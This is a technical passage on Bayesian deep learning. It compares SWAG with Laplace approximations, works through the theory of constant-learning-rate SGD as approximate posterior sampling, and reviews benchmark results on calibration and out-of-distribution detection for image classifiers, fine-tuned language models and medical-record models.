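$$q(w)=\mathcal N\big(w_{\text{MAP}},\,H^{-1}\big),\qquad H=\nabla^2U(w_{\text{MAP}})=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla^2\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w_{\text{MAP}})$$

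Laplace gives sharply curved directions a small variance because small changes along them spoil the fit. The one-parameter model from the table of measurements shows how SWAG differs. With four measurements, noise variance 4 and prior variance 1, the curvature is 1 + 4/4 = 2, so Laplace gives a variance of 0.5, which is the exact posterior variance. Gradient descent on all four measurements at once has no batch noise, so the iterates settle on a single point and SWAG gives a variance of zero. With random batches, the SWAG variance is positive, but its size depends on the batch size and the learning rate.

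The prior also affects Laplace more directly. In a direction the data do not constrain, the second term of $H$ vanishes and the variance is $\gamma^2$, the same as under the prior. SWAG's variance in such a direction depends on how far the iterates happened to move. This difference matters for large networks, which have many unconstrained directions. Laplace users can also tune the uncertainty by adjusting $\gamma$ after training, as Daxberger and colleagues recommend. Changing the prior in SWAG requires collecting new iterates.

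Laplace also relies on approximations. The full matrix $H$ is too large to compute for a big network, and it can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply negative variances. Implementations replace it with a simpler matrix that has no negative curvature, and they often treat only the last layer as uncertain, which is the default in the software Daxberger and colleagues released. Laplace can be applied to a network that someone else trained, with no further training. SWAG can start from such a network too, but has to train it for some more epochs.

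Maddox and colleagues describe SWAG as a "sample based Laplace approximation" because, in theory, the covariance of the iterates matches the inverse curvature under suitable conditions. The two can differ when the loss is not bowl-shaped. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues found that conventional training tends to stop near the edge of a wide flat region, close to a steep rise. This can favour SWAG, because its iterates have at least moved around the region, while the curvature at the stopping point describes the edge.

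## Theory: when training noise has the spread of the posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the iterates of SGD with a constant learning rate can serve as posterior samples. The iterates first move toward an optimum, then bounce around it, and eventually follow a fixed distribution, called the stationary distribution. Near a quadratic minimum, this distribution is normal and its width depends on the learning rate. At a suitable rate, it can be about as wide as the posterior.

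### The case of one weight

Suppose the loss, averaged over $N$ training examples, is $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $w$ is the only weight and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$ plus noise from the random choice of batch. If $c$ is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, a batch of $B$ examples has noise $\xi$ of variance $c/B$. A step with learning rate $r$ is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-r(hw+\xi)=(1-rh)\,w-r\xi$$

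The factor $1-rh$ pulls the weight towards the minimum, and the noise knocks it away again. If the variance of $w$ is $v$ before the step, it is $(1-rh)^2v+r^2c/B$ afterwards. The distribution stops changing when these are equal, which gives

$$v=\frac{rc}{Bh(2-rh)}$$

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for $0<rh<2$. At higher rates, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

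The posterior variance is about $1/(Nh)$ when the prior is weak, because the curvatures of the $N$ examples add up. This contains the size of the dataset but no learning rate or batch size, whereas the iterates' variance contains the learning rate and the batch size but not $N$. With $h=c=1$, $B=32$ and $r=0.01$, the iterates have a variance of 0.000157 for a dataset of any size:

| Examples $N$ | Posterior standard deviation | Iterates' standard deviation | Ratio | Learning rate needed for a match |
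|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0125 | 8.0 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0125 | 2.5 | 0.062 |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0125 | 0.36 | 0.0013 |

With 6,400 examples, the spread of the iterates nearly matches that of the posterior. With 100 examples, the posterior is eight times as wide as the spread of the iterates, and a 95% interval computed from the iterates contains only about 19% of the posterior probability. With 50,000 examples, the iterates are more spread out than the posterior.

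In principle the user can correct the width by changing the learning rate, but with 100 examples the rate has to be almost 50 times higher. Training a single weight with $h=1$ is still stable at that rate. In a network, the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all the others, so the rate that matches the posterior's width may be too high for stable training.

The table treats batch noise as if the dataset were infinite. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the variance for batches drawn without replacement, which in this notation is $\frac{N-B}{NB}c$. For 100 examples in batches of 32, this correction removes about a third of the noise variance, so the posterior is 9.7 times as wide as the spread of the iterates. If the batch is the whole dataset, there is no batch noise and SWAG estimates almost no uncertainty,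 even though full-batch training is most practical on small datasets, where the posterior is widest.

Shuffling the data reduces the spread further. The derivation assumes that every batch is an independent draw, but most training code shuffles the data and goes through each example once per epoch. The noise over an epoch then adds up to zero, so later batches partly undo the random movements from earlier ones. With 6,400 examples, an epoch has 200 steps, and the weights at the ends of epochs have only about 24% of the variance given by the formula. SWAG usually records weights at the ends of epochs, so in this example its standard deviation would be about half the posterior's, even at the learning rate derived to match it.

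### The general analysis and its four assumptions

With many weights, a matrix $A$ takes the place of the curvature $h$. It is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the average loss, so it equals the matrix $H$ of the Laplace approximation divided by $N$. A matrix $C$, the covariance of the gradients of individual examples, takes the place of $c$. Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions:

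1. The gradient noise is normal. The central limit theorem makes this plausible, since each batch gradient is an average over many examples.
2. The noise covariance $C$ is the same everywhere in the region that the iterates visit. Their later results also need it to have full rank, meaning that there is some noise in every direction.
3. The learning rate is small enough to treat the sequence of steps as continuous motion.
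4. The loss in that region is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.

The stationary distribution is then normal, centred on the minimum, and its covariance $\Sigma$ solves

$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A=\frac{r}{B}\,C$$

With one weight this reads $2hv=rc/B$, which is the earlier formula without its correction for finite steps. The posterior covariance under the same assumptions is $A^{-1}/N$. Mandt and colleagues looked for the learning rate that brings the stationary distribution as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer is

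$$r^*=\frac{2Bd}{N\,\mathrm{tr}\,C}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}\,C$, the trace of $C$, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so $\mathrm{tr}\,C/d$ is the average noise variance per weight. For one weight with $c=1$, 6,400 examples and batches of 32, the formula gives 0.01, the rate used in the table.

Momentum changes the width but not the shape of the stationary distribution. If each step keeps a fraction $1-\mu$ of the previous movement, the formulas hold with $r/\mu$ in place of $r$. The usual setting keeps 90%, so $\mu$ is 0.1 and the matching learning rate is ten times lower than without momentum.

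Later work has made parts of this theory more rigorous. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, proved that the iterates approach a normal distribution as the dataset grows, even if the loss isn't convex. They also found that the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $B/N$ for their spread to match the posterior's. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, treats a fixed, strongly convex loss, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. The paper cites an upper bound on the distance from normality that shrinks roughly as the square root of the learning rate.

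A normal distribution describes the iterates reasonably well when the model is small relative to the data. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), an earlier paper with the same analysis, presents the method specifically for the limit of large data. A network with more weights than training examples is far from that limit.

### The right width with the wrong shape

A single learning rate can correct only the overall width of the distribution, not its shape, which depends on the gradient noise. Maddox and colleagues illustrate the favourable case by running SGD on a two-weight quadratic loss with artificial noise that is equally strong in every direction. Then $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ is proportional to $A^{-1}$. The iterates spread much further along the shallow direction than the steep one, as posterior samples would.

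Real gradient noise tends to be different. When the model describes the data correctly and the dataset is large, $C$ equals $A$, so gradients vary most between examples in the directions of highest curvature. The covariance equation then has the solution

$$\Sigma=\frac{r}{2B}\,I$$

The iterates spread equally in all directions. Where curvature is high, they are pulled back harder, but the noise is stronger in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Mandt and colleagues derive this result. When the model is right and data are plentiful, individual iterates therefore contain no information about the shape of the posterior.

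If two weights have curvatures 1 and 0.01 and matching noise, their posterior variances are $1/N$ and $100/N$. At the best learning rate, the iterates have a variance of about $2/N$ in both directions, which is twice too large for the steep direction and 50 times too small for the shallow one. This rate fits the steep direction more closely because the Kullback–Leibler divergence it minimises is large when a distribution puts samples where the posterior has little probability.

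Mandt and colleagues showed experimentally how much this matters for models with only a few weights. They fitted linear regressions to a wine dataset and a protein dataset, and a logistic regression to a skin-colour dataset. They then computed the divergence from the posterior, which is zero for a perfect match. They compared a single learning rate with two kinds of preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. They also included stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds artificial noise to each step, in the comparison.

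| Method | Wine (4,898 examples) | Protein (45,730) | Skin (245,057) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, a separate rate for each weight | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioning matrix | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The full matrix is $\frac{2B}{N}C^{-1}$, and under the four assumptions it makes the iterates exact posterior samples. The small remaining error on the wine data comes partly from the finite steps, because the dataset is small and sampling its broad posterior requires a high learning rate. But a full matrix has $d^2$ entries, or a trillion for a network with a million weights. SWAG uses ordinary SGD with one learning rate, which has divergences of 18.7 and 1,000.9 in the table.

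Two papers give evidence that networks behave in the same way. For squared loss near a minimum, *TPV* (2025) finds that the total gradient noise is approximately proportional to the total curvature. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues measured the spread directly in a language model with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 training runs from the same point and tracked the variance between runs along the 20 directions of highest curvature. The variance levelled off at almost the same value in all 20 directions, whereas a posterior would have been narrower in the directions of higher curvature. This value rose in proportion to the learning rate.

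### Averages of iterates and the sandwich covariance

Averages of iterates behave differently from the iterates. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from a classical result about SGD with one new example per step and a learning rate that slowly decays. If the loss is strongly convex, the average of $n$ iterates is approximately normal around the optimum, with covariance

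$$\frac1n\,A^{-1}CA^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because $C$ sits between two copies of $A^{-1}$. It doesn't contain the learning rate because a higher rate makes the iterates fluctuate more but also makes their correlation with past positions decay faster, and the two effects cancel in a long average. When the model is correctly specified, so that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution of the data, $C=A$ and the sandwich reduces to the inverse Hessian $A^{-1}$. With $n=N$ this is the large-data posterior covariance.

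The posterior variance and the sandwich variance differ when the model is wrong. Suppose we estimate a mean from $N$ measurements whose true noise variance is 4, but the model assumes a variance of 1. The curvature is then 1 and the gradient variance is 4. Under a weak prior, the posterior variance is $1/N$. The sandwich variance is $4/N$, which is how much the estimate would actually vary if the data were collected again. HMC would return $1/N$ because it samples the posterior of the model it is given. A method that reproduced the sandwich variance would give a different answer from HMC but have better coverage.

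Maddox and colleagues use the sandwich result to link SWAG to the Laplace approximation. But the estimator that Chen and colleagues proved correct splits the run into consecutive stretches, averages the iterates within each, and takes the covariance of those averages, whereas SWAG normally takes the covariance of individual snapshots. If $C=A$, long averages have covariance proportional to $A^{-1}$, while snapshots taken at a constant learning rate vary equally in all directions. Maddox and colleagues also tried estimators based on averages and saw no improvement. *Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that available estimators of this covariance assume that the number of stretches and their length both grow without limit, but a SWAG run lasts a few dozen epochs, or at most a few hundred.

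Mandt and colleagues proposed a sampler that averages the iterates over one pass through the data and treats the average as a single posterior sample. On artificial data with 10,000 examples and ten weights, the covariance of these averages closely resembled the true posterior covariance. Negrea and colleagues showed that such an average is not, in general, a true posterior sample, because the terms Mandt and colleagues neglected are not small after a single pass.

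In the one-weight example, with 6,400 data points and independently drawn batches, the one-pass average has about 57% of the posterior variance. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, it has about 1%, because the weight barely moves in that direction during one pass. A higher learning rate would help there, but the steepest direction limits how high the rate can be. The method therefore needs a dataset that is large compared with the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. That ratio is high in large networks, which have many directions with almost no curvature.

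The centre of the distribution is less of a problem. Hu and colleagues prove that averaging doesn't in general remove the bias of constant-rate SGD. Their example is a loss that rises more gently on one side of its minimum. The iterates spend more time on the gentle side, which shifts their long-run average away from the minimum in that direction. The posterior mean is shifted in the same direction. In this example the same equation links the mean to the spread for both distributions, so if SGD had the posterior's spread, it would have nearly the posterior's mean too. SWA may therefore be closer to the posterior mean than the MAP solution is, although this calculation covers only one weight.

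### Classification data that a model can separate

All of this requires a minimum for the iterates to gather around, which classifiers trained without weight decay often lack. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof for linear classifiers trained without weight decay on separable data, where some weight vector $w_*$ classifies every training example correctly. From any finite setting of the weights, moving in the direction of $w_*$ makes every example's correct label more probable, which lowers the loss. The gradient is therefore never zero at a finite setting. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no finite MLE.

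Soudry and colleagues showed that the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles them. Over a few dozen epochs, a SWAG run may therefore look settled even though part of the measured variance is drift. Under a flat prior, there is also no posterior to compare it with, because the likelihood stays high however far the weights move in a separating direction. The distribution then has infinite total mass and cannot be normalised. Weight decay restores a finite optimum, and a normal prior makes the posterior proper.

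However, neither of them restores the noise. The gradient of a correctly and confidently classified example is close to zero, so batches of such examples have nearly the same gradient. In *TPV*, the gradient noise for squared loss likewise shrinks with the network's remaining errors on the training data. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has little noise to spread its iterates, but its posterior can still be wide because many weight settings may fit the same data equally well and make different predictions on other data.

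### Tests of the assumptions on deep networks

In the appendices of the SWAG paper, Maddox and colleagues checked two of the four assumptions using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. They estimated $\mathrm{tr}\,C$ throughout training for VGG-16 and PreResNet-164. It changed a good deal in a run from scratch but was nearly constant in the late phase, when the learning rate is constant and SWAG collects its weights. This is consistent with the assumption of constant noise, although they point out that the noise could still change in individual directions while the total stays constant.

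They then put the estimates into the formula for $r^*$. The predicted learning rates were about ten times too large to use. Their minimum was between 1 and 3, while standard rates are 0.1 or 0.01. Maddox and colleagues suspect that the noise is confined to far fewer directions than the network has weights. If so, $d$ in the formula should be an effective number of weights, which would lower the predicted rate. If the formula is right instead, training at a tenth of the predicted rate gives a tenth of the best-matching variance, because the variance of the iterates is proportional to the learning rate. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is correct, because the formula also assumes a quadratic loss, and that assumption failed its test.

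The Hessian of a trained PreResNet-164 had eigenvalues ranging from −272 to 3,580. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one eigenvector, so a negative one means that the loss curves downwards in that direction. The most negative eigenvalue was about 8% of the size of the largest, which seems too big to be numerical error. The quadratic theory has no stationary distribution in such a direction, because the average gradient pushes the weights away from the centre. Something in the real loss must eventually stop them, but a normal distribution derived from the curvature at one point cannot describe where they stop.

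Another complication is that the curvature varies from batch to batch. Ignashin and colleagues include this in a one-weight model. If the curvature has variance $\Gamma$ between batches, the stationary variance becomes

$$v=\frac{rc/B}{h(2-rh)-r\Gamma}$$

With $h=1$ and $r=0.01$, the variance doubles when $\Gamma$ is about 100. As $\Gamma$ approaches about 200, the denominator approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. The smaller the average curvature, the less variation it takes to reach that point.

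Batch normalisation also affects how SGD compares with the posterior, because it makes many layers insensitive to the overall scale of their weights. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) studies such networks, whose weights settle at a distance from zero that depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the gradient noise. The likelihood does not depend on that distance, so the distance has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. SGD and the posterior can therefore place the weights at different distances from zero, but in these layers the difference does not affect predictions.

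### Directions that the iterates barely explore

Despite the failed assumptions, Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG captured some of the posterior's shape. They plotted the loss for PreResNet-164 along the directions in which the SWAG distribution was widest. SWAG had more variance where the loss was flatter, and its contours lined up well with those of the posterior density. SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance in these directions.

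This result need not conflict with the equal spread that Ignashin and colleagues measured, because the two experiments covered different directions. Maddox and colleagues picked the directions in which the iterates had travelled farthest. Iterates can travel far only where the loss rises slowly, so we should expect some agreement between SWAG and the posterior in those directions. The experiment doesn't test whether SWAG is wide in every direction where the posterior is wide. Maddox and colleagues expect that it isn't, and that it understates the variance in a typical direction.

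Their reason is that the iterates occupy a tiny subspace. The deviations of 20 iterates span at most 20 dimensions. In a network with a million weights, a random unit vector's projection onto that subspace has an expected squared length of at most 20 in a million. The diagonal part of SWAG adds some variance to every weight, but it estimates that variance from the same iterates.

*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites evidence that SGD in classification tasks moves mostly within the few directions of highest curvature. The data constrain the posterior most in these directions. An extreme case shows why SGD moves so little in the others. If the network's outputs on the training data don't depend on some combination of weights, every batch has a gradient of exactly zero in that direction. The weights stay where they started, or shrink towards zero under weight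 decay, and the iterates have no spread once the shrinking is over. The posterior in that direction, however, is as wide as the prior. Wide directions are common, since most individual weights varied almost as much as under the prior when Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled networks with HMC.

In directions with slight curvature, the problem is that the starting point influences the iterates for a long time. This influence lasts roughly $1/(rh)$ steps, which is 100 steps in the one-weight example but 10,000, or 50 epochs, with a hundredth of the curvature. Ignashin and colleagues found in theory and in small experiments that the variance in nearly flat directions keeps growing throughout training. The width that SWAG fits in those directions therefore depends on when the user stops the run. Their analysis assumes that batches are drawn independently, and the growth may be slower with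 shuffled data.

Maddox and colleagues see an advantage in the narrow subspace, because moving the weights along directions of high curvature changes the predictions quickly. The flat directions may matter little for test inputs that resemble the training data. But a direction can be flat because no training example depends on it, and the predictions for an unusual input may well depend on it. For such an input, the posterior's predictions would vary widely, while SWAG's would hardly vary.

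*Almost Bayesian* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis, in which SGD in effect reweights the posterior by how easily training can reach each region, so its solutions are more concentrated than posterior samples. *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) offers a remedy for problems where we know which directions the data don't inform. The method tunes the learning rate to match the posterior in the directions the data do inform, and draws the other components directly from the prior. SWAG has no such step, and finding the directions that need it in a large network would take a lot of computation.

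## Benchmark experiments that score predictions without a sampled posterior

The theory suggests that SWAG will often get the width or shape of a large network's posterior wrong. Its predictions may still be good, and most published tests of SWAG examine only its predictions. Researchers train networks on a standard dataset, score the predictions on held-out data and compare SWAG with other practical methods. They never sample the posterior, so a method can score well even if its distribution is very different from the posterior.

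### The original image experiments

Maddox and colleagues trained three image classifiers (VGG-16, PreResNet-164 and WideResNet-28x10) on each of the two CIFAR datasets. SWA and SWAG collected weights after epoch 160 of 300, and SWAG used 30 draws at test time. The table gives CIFAR-100 results averaged over three runs. It includes temperature scaling of the SWA network and a Laplace approximation whose width the researchers tuned on held-out data.

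| Method | VGG-16 NLL | VGG-16 ECE | PreResNet-164 NLL | PreResNet-164 ECE | WideResNet NLL | WideResNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 1.731 | 0.187 | 0.947 | 0.101 | 0.796 | 0.048 |
| Laplace | 1.192 | 0.078 | 0.788 | 0.016 | 0.769 | 0.038 |
| SWA | 1.278 | 0.151 | 0.737 | 0.070 | 0.668 | 0.068 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1.039 | 0.029 | 0.677 | 0.018 | 0.613 | 0.022 |
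| SWAG-Diagonal | 1.016 | 0.082 | 0.684 | 0.024 | 0.615 | 0.032 |
| SWAG | 0.948 | 0.040 | 0.660 | 0.059 | 0.608 | 0.011 |

SWAG had the lowest NLL in the table for all three networks. With PreResNet-164, it had a lower NLL than SWA despite classifying slightly fewer test images correctly (79.9% against 80.2%), so the gain came from more suitable confidence in its predictions. The comparison with Laplace is harder to interpret because Laplace was also less accurate than SWAG, at 78.5%, which is about the same as ordinary SGD.

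The calibration results are mixed. For VGG-16, SWAG cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.187 to 0.040. For PreResNet-164, its ECE of 0.059 was more than twice that of SWAG-Diagonal and almost four times that of Laplace. SWAG's extra spread may have pushed this network from overconfidence into underconfidence, which also raises ECE. In one case, WideResNet on CIFAR-10, SWAG also had a worse NLL than SWA (0.112 against 0.108). SWA's ECE there was already below 0.01, which left little overconfidence to correct.

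Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved between 73% and 91% of SWAG's NLL improvement over SWA on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it achieved 84% for one network and 96% for the other. Most of SWAG's NLL gain on ordinary test images is therefore available without approximating the posterior.

The comparison also did not include a faithful posterior sampler. The closest method was SGLD, which had an NLL of 0.698 for PreResNet-164. But Maddox and colleagues had to reduce the noise it adds to 0.0005 of the published size to keep training from diverging. The amount of noise determines how wide a distribution SGLD samples, so its score cannot be used as an estimate of the posterior's score.

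SWAG had a clearer advantage when the test images came from a different source. Maddox and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, a set of photographs with nearly the same classes. For PreResNet-164, the NLL was 1.355 with SWA, 1.223 with temperature scaling and 0.971 with SWAG. For VGG-16, temperature scaling slightly worsened SWA's NLL. A temperature fitted to one kind of image may not suit another, whereas SWAG's sampled networks can disagree more when the images change. SWAG was still poorly calibrated on STL-10, with an ECE between 0.10 and 0.15. Some of that error was unavoidable because STL-10 includes a monkey class that CIFAR-10 lacks.

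Another experiment tested whether the networks were less certain about classes they had never seen. Maddox and colleagues trained WideResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. The distance between the entropy distributions for familiar and unfamiliar classes was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for SGD and 1.68 for SWA. SWAG therefore separated the two groups much better than SWA, but only slightly better than SGD, which does not model uncertainty in the weights.

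The comparison with deep ensembles covers one case, PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. A single SWAG run had an NLL of 0.6595, which was better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks (0.6922) but worse than an ensemble of five (0.6478). Three SWAG runs together reached 0.6178. The ensemble of three ordinary networks was more accurate than the single SWAG run, at 82.1%.

Outside image classification, the gain over SWA was smaller. For a recurrent language model, SWAG reduced test perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per word) from 56.7 to 56.3 on one dataset and from 65.0 to 64.1 on another. Both reductions equal about 0.01 in NLL per word.

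### What the loss cross-sections can show

Maddox and colleagues also offered geometric evidence that SWAG fits the posterior locally: their plots in which SWAG was wider where the loss was flatter and lined up with its contours. To make them, they took the eigenvectors $v_i$ of the SWAG covariance, ordered by how much SWAG varies along them. They moved the weights away from the SWA solution along each one and recorded the training loss, including the weight-decay penalty:

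$$\phi_i(t)=L(\bar w+t\,v_i)$$

This loss is the potential energy $U(w)$ from HMC, up to scaling and a constant. They also mapped the loss over two planes, one through the first and second eigenvectors and one through the third and fourth. They found the same pattern with VGG-16 and on CIFAR-10.

The evidence covers only directions that SWAG selected. The reported match is in alignment and relative width, neither of which would change if every SWAG standard deviation doubled. The plots are therefore better evidence for the shape of SWAG's distribution in those directions than for its overall width.

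A cross-section is also limited because it holds everything else fixed. Suppose two weights have a normal posterior in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the second weight is fixed at its mean, the first has a variance of only $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so a plot of the loss along the first weight would make the posterior look less than half as wide as it is. The two widths agree only along the posterior's principal axes. In a network, a cross-section fixes every perpendicular direction at once, so a SWAG distribution that matches it could still be much too narrow.

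### Sampling around each network in an ensemble

Three SWAG runs scored better than three ordinary networks, but each SWAG run benefits from both weight averaging and sampling. Adding MultiSWA, the ensemble of SWA networks, to the comparison separates the two effects because it averages weights without sampling.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov compared deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, using the same number of training runs for each. They trained PreResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images corrupted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity.

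MultiSWAG and MultiSWA typically had a better NLL than deep ensembles when there were few training runs or the corruption was severe. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG's NLL remained much better than that of both alternatives even with many runs. With ten runs per method, MultiSWAG was also better calibrated at the higher severities. All three methods used the same amount of training compute, but MultiSWAG used 200 networks to predict each image and the other two used ten. MultiSWA's advantage over deep ensembles shows that part of the gain comes from averaging weights, so only the difference between MultiSWAG and MultiSWA measures what sampling around each solution adds.

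A second experiment varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with and without shuffling 20% of the labels. As ordinary networks get wider, their test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. SWAG reduced the rise and MultiSWAG removed it. Deep ensembles behaved much like MultiSWAG, with accuracy about 1–2% lower, so separate training runs seem to account for most of MultiSWAG's effect on double descent.

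Wilson and Izmailov argue that an accurate model average needs neither posterior samples nor a faithful approximation of the posterior, because it is more efficient to look for networks that fit the data well but make different predictions. They do not treat these scores as proof that MultiSWAG resembles the posterior. Their argument is a good reason to judge a method by its predictions, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence about how well the method approximates the posterior.

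In *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Holodnak and Wollaber (2021) tested more directly whether exploring around each solution helps. They built ensembles of up to 16 networks on CIFAR-10, using three architectures and repeating each experiment five times. In one version, training finished with ten epochs at a small constant learning rate, and they compared ensembles that kept only the final weights from each run with ensembles that kept the weights from all ten epochs. Their main measure was the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better.

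The two kinds of ensemble had almost identical Brier scores, so keeping more than one set of weights from the constant-rate epochs added almost nothing. The epochs did improve each network, and for two of the architectures both kinds of ensemble scored considerably better than ensembles trained without them. Holodnak and Wollaber also tried Bayesian inference on the last layer alone, including HMC on a reduced set of training examples, with little or no improvement in most cases. Adding another independent network improved the Brier score every time.

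This result doesn't contradict the MultiSWAG experiments. Holodnak and Wollaber averaged the predictions of raw iterates instead of drawing from a fitted distribution. They collected those iterates at a low learning rate, which probably made the networks very similar, and they suggest that a higher rate might work better. They also tested on clean images, whereas MultiSWAG's largest gains came on heavily corrupted ones.

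### Fine-tuned language models

Language models often become overconfident when fine-tuned on a small dataset. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, tested whether SWAG and Laplace correct this in RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model. They used a compressed low-rank adapter, in which training changes only a small square matrix for each adapted layer. The table shows their results with 256 trainable numbers per matrix. The tasks are judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

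| Task | NLL, no sampling | NLL, SWAG | NLL, Laplace | ECE, no sampling | ECE, SWAG | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.516 | 0.367 | 0.373 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| MRPC | 0.450 | 0.301 | 0.263 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| RTE | 0.644 | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| SST-2 | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.131 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

Both methods improved both scores on every task and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Laplace had the better NLL on three of the four tasks.

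The gap was larger on LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. On ARC-C, a set of difficult science questions, SWAG reduced the ECE from 0.299 to 0.205, while Laplace with adapters of the same size reduced it from 0.233 to 0.079. On the easier ARC-E, SWAG had a lower ECE than Laplace (0.051 against 0.085) but a worse NLL (0.60 against 0.53).

Dubovik and colleagues conclude that the choice of Bayesian method matters for large models, but the settings may explain part of the difference between the Laplace approximation and SWAG. They chose the prior for the Laplace approximation after training by maximising the marginal likelihood, the $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule. This adjusts the width of the distribution to the data, and SWAG had no such adjustment. On LLaMA2-7B, SWAG also collected weights at a tenth of the original learning rate, which in theory gives a tenth of the variance.

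Their experiments also show how much correlations between weights can matter. With ordinary low-rank adapters on CoLA, a diagonal SWAG distribution had an NLL of 0.675, no better than the 0.652 of the fine-tuned model without sampling. Storing two deviations lowered the NLL to 0.390, and storing ten lowered it to 0.365. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, SWAG-Diagonal achieved most of the gain. However, the covariance formula in their paper omits the division by $K-1$. If their code does the same, storing more deviations also widens the distribution, which may explain part of the improvement on CoLA.

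SWAG improved NLL but made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Dubovik and colleagues fine-tuned models on CoLA and used the entropy of the predictions to detect sentences from MRPC and SST-2. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar sentence gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The model with ordinary adapters had an AUROC of 0.67 for MRPC and 0.75 for SST-2. Adding SWAG lowered these to 0.44 and 0.48. SWAG made the model less certain about unfamiliar sentences, but left it at least as uncertain about familiar ones.

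SWAG did better with the compressed adapters, scoring 0.73 and 0.74, against 0.70 and 0.84 without sampling. Most of this came from the sampled networks' individual entropies. The disagreement between the networks, which is the epistemic part, scored only 0.58 and 0.64.

### Medical records, air quality and film reviews

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared SWAG with several other methods on networks trained from scratch on tens of thousands of examples per task. One of these methods is mean-field variational inference, which learns a separate normal distribution for every weight during training. Their own method writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learns distributions over their entries. They measured how well disagreement between sampled networks detected unfamiliar inputs. These inputs were news articles for a classifier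 of film reviews, and records of newborns for a model that predicts deaths in adult intensive care.

| Method | Film reviews, NLL | News articles, AUROC | Intensive care, NLL | Newborns, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.490 | – | 0.284 | – |
| Five-network deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.657 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.552 | 0.622 | 0.401 | 0.770 |
| Low-rank method | 0.527 | 0.640 | 0.433 | 0.802 |
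| SWAG | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.359 | 0.634 |

SWAG had a worse NLL than one ordinary network on both tasks, the opposite of the usual result on CIFAR. It also had the lowest AUROC in both columns. Toure and Stephens used SWAG as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than Maddox and colleagues did.

The intensive-care scores need particular caution because only the ordinary network had a better NLL than a constant forecast. About 8.4% of the patients died, and forecasting 8.4% for everyone would give an NLL of about 0.29. SWAG still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting death, so its poor NLL came from the size of its probabilities, not their order.

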